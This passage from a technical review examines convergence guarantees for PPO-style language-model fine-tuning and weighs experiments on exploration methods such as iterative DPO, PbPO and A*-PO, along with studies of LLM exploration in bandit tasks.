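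A bound on the gradient does not bound regret. For example, the earlier policy that nearly always answers "Sydney" has a squared gradient length of only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Ignoring constants, a 1/√N guarantee would need about 2.5 × 10¹¹ updates to rule out such a policy, and even then only on average over the run.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyze PPO itself in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, bounding the gradient and the critic's error together. They assume that the critic can represent the true values, that its training loss is well behaved near the solution, and that every relevant action keeps a minimum probability. They state that the guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO". *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) also relies on regularity assumptions, including bounded gradients of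 the log-probabilities.

Su and colleagues' bound on the squared gradient contains a floor that more training doesn't remove. Suppose that advantages and gradients of log-probabilities have size at most 1. The squared gradient then can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With c = 0.2 and an average KL divergence of up to 0.01 between the old and new policies, clipping alone adds 2.9 to the floor. For a 100-token response, the drift between the two policies adds another 9.7. These two terms total less than 1 only if the KL limit is below about 0.0008. If the step sizes and the KL limit shrink on a suitable schedule, the bound does go to zero, at a rate of T^(−2/5) for T updates.

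*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence to the best penalized policy, a much stronger result than showing that the gradient becomes small. The method trains a model for users who will draw N responses and keep the best. Each update maximizes an approximate objective minus a penalty for moving away from the latest policy. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of updates if the objective is concave, λ is positive, and the learner solves each update exactly over all possible distributions.

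The exponential rate can be very slow. For N = 4 and rewards between 0 and 1, the growth factor behind it is 1 + λ/12 per update. At λ = 0.0001, a value from the paper's experiments, doubling takes about 83,000 updates. The paper's theorem for approximate updates adds an error term divided by λ. With eight samples per prompt, as in the experiments, the paper's bound on the sampling error allows this term to be as large as 360,000. The practical version replaces the penalty for each move with PPO's clipping, and the theorem covers this only if the resulting error is small for every possible response.

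### What developers report using

There is no single method to analyze, because the recipes for leading open models show little consensus, even on which objective to optimize, according to Huang and colleagues. Most of the recipes that the 2026 theory papers cite date from 2025. DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, combine a clipped objective with periodic resets of the reference model, much like PPO-Lite. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and by response length. Many developers use separate upper and lower clipping limits, and GSPO clips the ratio of the whole response. Asynchronous training has become more common, so stale data is a more pressing problem than it was for the original methods.

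The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used a method that is closer to the exponential update. It adjusts the policy to minimize the average of

(λ·log(π(a | x)/πₜ(a | x)) − (r(x, a) − mean reward for x))²

over responses from the latest policy, πₜ. If the formula subtracted the right constant for each prompt in place of the mean reward, an exact minimizer would be πₜ·exp(r/λ), renormalized. With the mean, the minimizer is slightly off, and Huang and colleagues control the error with a larger λ. Their bound for this method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 scored responses, compared with 1/ε³ for PPO-NoClip, under the same linear assumptions. OAPL and KARL, two methods from 2026, use objectives of the same kind, while A*-PO keeps the reference fixed.

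Even the Kimi objective uses only the rewards in the current batch, so the new probability of an unsampled response depends on how the network generalizes. The algorithm with a proof instead uses a predictor fitted to every reward so far.

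## Have methods derived from bandit theory improved fine-tuning in experiments?

Several methods with bandit-style guarantees have matched or beaten standard baselines on language models of up to seven billion parameters. Much of the improvement seems to come from newly collected comparisons, better use of a reward model or sampling that takes less compute, and the experiments often simplify or skip the step that the theorem covers. Levy and Mansour, and Attias and colleagues, tested their algorithms only on OpenML classification data, so neither paper shows how OPO-CMAB or vanilla policy optimization would perform on a language model.

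### Fresh comparisons without the exploration step

Xiong and colleagues collect new comparisons in batches. For each prompt, one response comes from a main policy, the KL-penalized optimum for the current reward estimate. The other comes from an exploring policy, which the learner chooses to differ from the main policy where past comparisons leave the reward most uncertain. A constraint lets the exploring policy move further from the main policy only if the expected information justifies the distance.

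Suppose that rewards are linear in d known features, and let s be the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward difference allowed. At least one of the main policies then comes within ε of the best penalized value after on the order of

d² / (s²·ε²)

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, s = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 25 million. A simpler version takes the second response from the reference model, but its guarantee requires stored comparisons that already cover good responses.

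The first experiment used the simpler version. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Ordinary DPO was given about 77,000 comparisons at the start. The iterative method, which also used DPO for its updates, started with 25,000 and collected 52,000 more over three rounds.

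| Method | New labels from the judge | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | No | 0.27 |
| DPO | No | 2.15 |
| RSO | No | 2.25 |
| Multi-step RSO | No | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 2.67 |

RSO fits a reward model to the stored comparisons, uses rejection sampling to draw better responses, labels them with the same reward model and trains on them with DPO. The multi-step version approaches the penalized optimum gradually, so it rejects fewer samples. This version achieved 0.44 of the 0.52 improvement over DPO without any new labels from the judge, so most of the gain doesn't depend on new feedback or exploration.

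With GPT-4 as a second judge, the iterative model beat DPO on 42 of 100 prompts, lost on 13 and tied on 45. Xiong and colleagues report that it scored 0.59 on prompts from a different dataset, counting each tie as half a win, but the 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties they list give 0.52.

A second experiment, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, did include an exploring policy, though a different one from the theorem's. This policy drew eight responses from the main policy and chose the one with the highest reward score, so it favored responses with high estimated rewards regardless of how uncertain those estimates were. After three rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.2%, well ahead of ordinary DPO. A later run with a stronger reward model and better prompts raised the win rate to 34.8%, the paper's headline figure.

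Neither experiment included PPO, and both used three rounds of data collection, whereas the theorem requires about 650 when d is 100. The experiments are good evidence that training on new responses helps, but they don't test whether seeking out uncertain ones does.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

Xie and colleagues introduced XPO, the version of DPO with an exploration bonus, in 2024. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) cites Xie and colleagues' main argument for the bonus, which is that a learner relying on the randomness of its own policy may need a number of samples exponential in 1/λ. Greedy sampling has the same problem when the penalty is weak. XPO's guarantee avoids the exponential factor.

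Li and colleagues also prove that one common kind of bonus has no effect. The learner fits a reward function to the comparisons while also trying to raise the highest penalized value that any policy could achieve under that function. This is meant to keep rewards optimistic wherever the data allow. By the formula for the penalized optimum, the highest value is the average of λ·log Z(x). But comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the learner can raise the bonus without limit by adding the same amount to every reward, which leaves the policy unchanged.

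The argument depends on the level of the reward being free. If the learner instead had to keep the average reward under π0 at zero for every prompt, the bonus would equal λ times the average of KL(π0, π), so it would favor moving away from the reference model. This follows from a short calculation that is not in the paper. The method by Cen and colleagues, one of those that Li and colleagues criticize, may avoid the problem in this way. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its bonus as derived from a "calibrated policy".

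Li and colleagues' own bonus pushes harder toward responses that are rare under the reference model. In their experiments with several language models, it generally did better than iterative DPO without a bonus, and the best version also beat XPO and two other bonus methods. These results are more direct evidence for exploration than Xiong and colleagues provide. But rarity under the reference model doesn't measure uncertainty, because a response stays rare under that model however often the learner tries it. OPO-CMAB's bonus, by contrast, shrinks as the learner tries an action.

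### A regret bound with experiments on both parts

PbPO, the method that Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proposes, comes closer to a test of its own theorem. In each round, the theoretical version does the following:

1. It chooses an exploring policy whose responses differ from the latest policy's in features that past comparisons cover poorly.
2. It draws one response from each of the two policies and asks for a comparison.
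3. It keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best fit. It then chooses the policy with the largest improvement over the previous one under the least favorable of these functions.

For rewards linear in d features, the regret after T comparisons is at most of order d·√T, up to logarithmic factors, times the usual factor of about exp(B) for comparisons. Jia also proves a lower bound of order d·√T. The regret includes only the policies from step 3, so the exploring policy can write terrible responses without adding to it. This suits fine-tuning, since only a judge sees those responses.

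Jia ran a practical version on LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, with GPT-4 supplying the comparisons. It collected 300 batches of 32, or 9,600 comparisons. Average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning was as follows:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| DPO on stored comparisons | 49.7% | 65.9% |
| PPO on stored comparisons | 49.2% | 67.2% |
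| DPO with new comparisons | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| PPO with new comparisons | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| PbPO | 57.1% | 71.8% |

A variant with a reward for each token did slightly better still, at 57.6% and 72.4%. The online versions of DPO and PPO also had new comparisons, so new data alone can't explain PbPO's lead.

Jia also removed each part in turn. The final accuracy was lower without the exploring policy and much lower without the worst-case choice in step 3. The worst-case choice looks more like caution, though Jia describes both parts as exploration. It keeps the policy from optimizing for rewards that the data don't firmly support, similar to the pessimism that Xiong and colleagues use for fixed datasets. The ablation suggests that guarding against errors in the reward model mattered more than seeking out uncertain responses.

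PbPO's lead over PPO may be overstated. PPO with new comparisons improved on supervised fine-tuning by only 1.5 points for LLaMA2, so better tuning of PPO might have narrowed the gap. Jia also did not compare PbPO with GRPO. The experiments measured benchmark accuracy, while the theorem bounds regret in terms of reward.

The implementation keeps one important assumption, that the reward is linear in fixed features, by using a linear layer on top of a frozen network as its reward model. Nothing guarantees that GPT-4's preferences are linear in those features. The implementation also replaces the exact optimization in step 3 with alternating gradient steps. Even for the exact algorithm, the theorem would be uninformative for a run of this length, because LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 features in its last layer, so d·√T falls below T only after about 17 million comparisons.

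### Leaving exploration out

By contrast, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* that a learner doesn't need an exploration bonus if the reference model solves every training prompt at least occasionally. Their method, A*-PO, is for tasks where a checker scores a correct response 1 and any other response 0.

Before training, the learner draws N responses to each prompt from the reference model and estimates the best penalized value for that prompt:

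V(x) = λ·log(average of exp(r/λ) over the N responses)

It then trains the policy by least squares. In each step, the current policy writes one response per prompt, and the learner reduces

(λ·log(π(a | x)/π0(a | x)) − (r(x, a) − V(x)))²

If V is exact, the formula for the penalized optimum implies that this expression is zero for π* on every response, regardless of which policy generated it. The target therefore stays fixed, and the learner needs neither a critic nor a group of responses at each step.

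The theorem bounds how far the policy's expected reward falls short of that of π*. It assumes that the policy class contains π* and that the reference model solves every prompt with at least some fixed probability. If the underlying regression method has regret of order √T, the main term falls only like T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many responses. For policies with linear scores, a second theorem gives a much faster rate of T^(−1/2) under an extra condition on the features.

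Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 7,500 competition problems and compared A*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL, another method based on regression. Each entry gives the accuracy on MATH500 and the training time on four H100 processors:

| Model size | PPO | GRPO | REBEL | A*-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57.0%, 10.8 h | 58.0%, 15.0 h | 57.8%, 10.3 h | 57.8%, 6.9 h |
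| 3 billion | 65.8%, 13.6 h | 66.0%, 18.3 h | 67.0%, 12.9 h | 66.2%, 8.8 h |
| 7 billion | 74.4%, 20.5 h | 73.2%, 20.2 h | 74.6%, 14.7 h | 76.2%, 11.0 h |

With 500 test problems, each accuracy score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the methods are hard to tell apart by accuracy, but the time saving is clear.

GRPO sampled only two responses per prompt, which makes it a weak baseline. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, a pair of responses is uninformative 82% of the time, compared with 43% for a group of eight. But larger groups would have taken longer, so the comparison may still be fair when compute is limited.

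The implementation also departs from the theorem by using λ = 0.5 to estimate V but λ = 0.001 in the squared loss, which changes what the experiment tests. Suppose that one of the eight initial responses to a prompt was correct. V is then about 0.29, so the squared loss for a correct response is zero only if λ·log(π/π0) equals 0.71. With λ = 0.001, that means multiplying the response's probability by exp(710). This is impossible unless its reference probability was at most exp(−710), so no ordinary policy can bring the loss to zero.

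Even if training multiplied a response's probability by exp(20), the first term would be only 0.02. The gradient is therefore almost proportional to (r − V)·∇log π, which is REINFORCE with a baseline computed in advance. This probably explains both the speed and the competitive accuracy, but it means that the results provide little evidence about regression toward π*.

In another test relevant to exploration, Brantley and colleagues removed the prompts on which all eight initial responses were wrong. Training took 28% less time and accuracy didn't fall, so those prompts seem to have contributed little in that run. This fits the assumption behind the theorem, but a method with better exploration might still have succeeded on them.

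Another experiment used A*-PO and PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of reasoning. Average accuracy on four sets of contest problems was almost the same, 21.6% with A*-PO and 21.5% with PPO, but A*-PO took 49 hours and PPO took 88. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained with PPO solved 55% at least once and the one trained with A*-PO solved 51%. The difference is five problems out of 120, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the faster method led to less varied answers.

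### Choosing which responses to label

When people supply the feedback, their labels may cost more than computation, so an algorithm that chooses more useful questions could save a lot of money. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by treating the choice of response pairs as a dueling bandit. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty considerably improved the reward model in that study. The language model stayed fixed, so the study did not test policy optimization.

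Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, update both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive. The reward model ends in an ensemble of small networks, which lets the algorithm estimate how uncertain each reward is and use this when selecting a pair of responses. They then train the language model with a version of REINFORCE, in which the signal for a response is its predicted probability of beating the other, minus one half.

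They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human judges. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched an offline baseline that used 200,000. The baseline collected all its responses from the initial model, fitted a reward model once and then optimized against it.

That tenfold saving is the largest effect among these experiments, but it comes from the full algorithm, which does more than use uncertainty. It also gets fresh responses from an improving policy, refits its reward model continually and adds a small positive constant to every learning signal. Without the constant, performance in the online runs eventually collapsed unless the researchers lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier checkpoint, and both remedies gave worse results. The comparison with the offline baseline therefore doesn't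 show how much of the saving comes from using uncertainty.

The team also reports a negative result relevant to XPO and iterative DPO. When they updated the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model, the best version they found improved somewhat on the offline baseline but was not competitive with their online method.

The paper reaches its claim of a thousandfold saving by extrapolating to a million labels, five times the number of training prompts in the experiment. The same simulated judge supplied both the training labels and the final win rates, so the win rates can't reveal over-optimization to that judge.

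### Changing the objective or the model's own behavior

Another idea is to make exploration worthwhile without a bonus. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, score a policy by the best of M tries, averaged over the learner's uncertainty about the rewards. Suppose that exactly one of two actions gives a reward of 1, and the learner estimates a 75% chance that it is the first. With a single try, the best policy always takes the first action. With two tries, the best policy takes the first action 75% of the time, which raises the chance of at least one success from 75% to 81%.

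In simulated bandits with ten actions and 1,000 rounds, this objective gave regret similar to that of UCB and Thompson sampling. Nishimori and colleagues leave a regret bound to a follow-up by Tong and colleagues, which covers two tries. A version of PPO with the new objective did better than PPO with an entropy bonus on MinAtar, a set of small video games, and about as well as a tuned version on the larger game Craftax. Nishimori and colleagues did not test the objective on a language model, and their exact formula requires a value for every action, which is impossible when the actions are texts.

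Some developers already train language models for the best of several attempts, usually with fixed rewards from a checker. If p is the chance of solving a prompt in one attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.01, a small increase in p raises this chance by about 7.5 times as much as it raises p, while at p = 0.9 the effect is close to zero. The objective therefore shifts training toward hard prompts, although it cannot help with prompts on which no sampled response succeeds.

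Fine-tuning can also change how a model explores a new problem. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters a row of buttons with unknown average rewards. Each model had 50 turns and saw its past choices and rewards as text. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models usually settled early on the best button they had found, like the greedy learner that abandons the better action after one unlucky trial.

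The largest model's poor choices came mainly from failing to take the right action after identifying it. When Schmied and colleagues had the model write out the UCB algorithm and follow it, it identified the action with the highest UCB value 87% of the time. In those cases, it took that action in only 21% of turns, and in 58% it took the best-scoring action among those it had already tried.

The team then fine-tuned the two smaller models with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty, rewarding them for the payoffs they collected, and regret fell. The smallest model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried, dropped during the first 10,000 updates but ended 12 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning. The model still explored less well than UCB. Adding a reward of 1 for each button tried for the first time raised coverage from about 50% to 70% and reduced regret further.

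This bonus rewards the model for a behavior that Schmied and colleagues want it to learn, whereas the one in OPO-CMAB corrects for uncertainty in a fitted predictor while the training algorithm collects data. Their result shows that ordinary reward training doesn't reliably produce good exploration even on small bandits, where the best strategy is well known. Two simpler remedies worked at least as well. Making the largest model try every button once at the start almost closed its gap to UCB without any fine-tuning. Training the smallest model to imitate examples of UCB's choices brought its regret close to UCB's.
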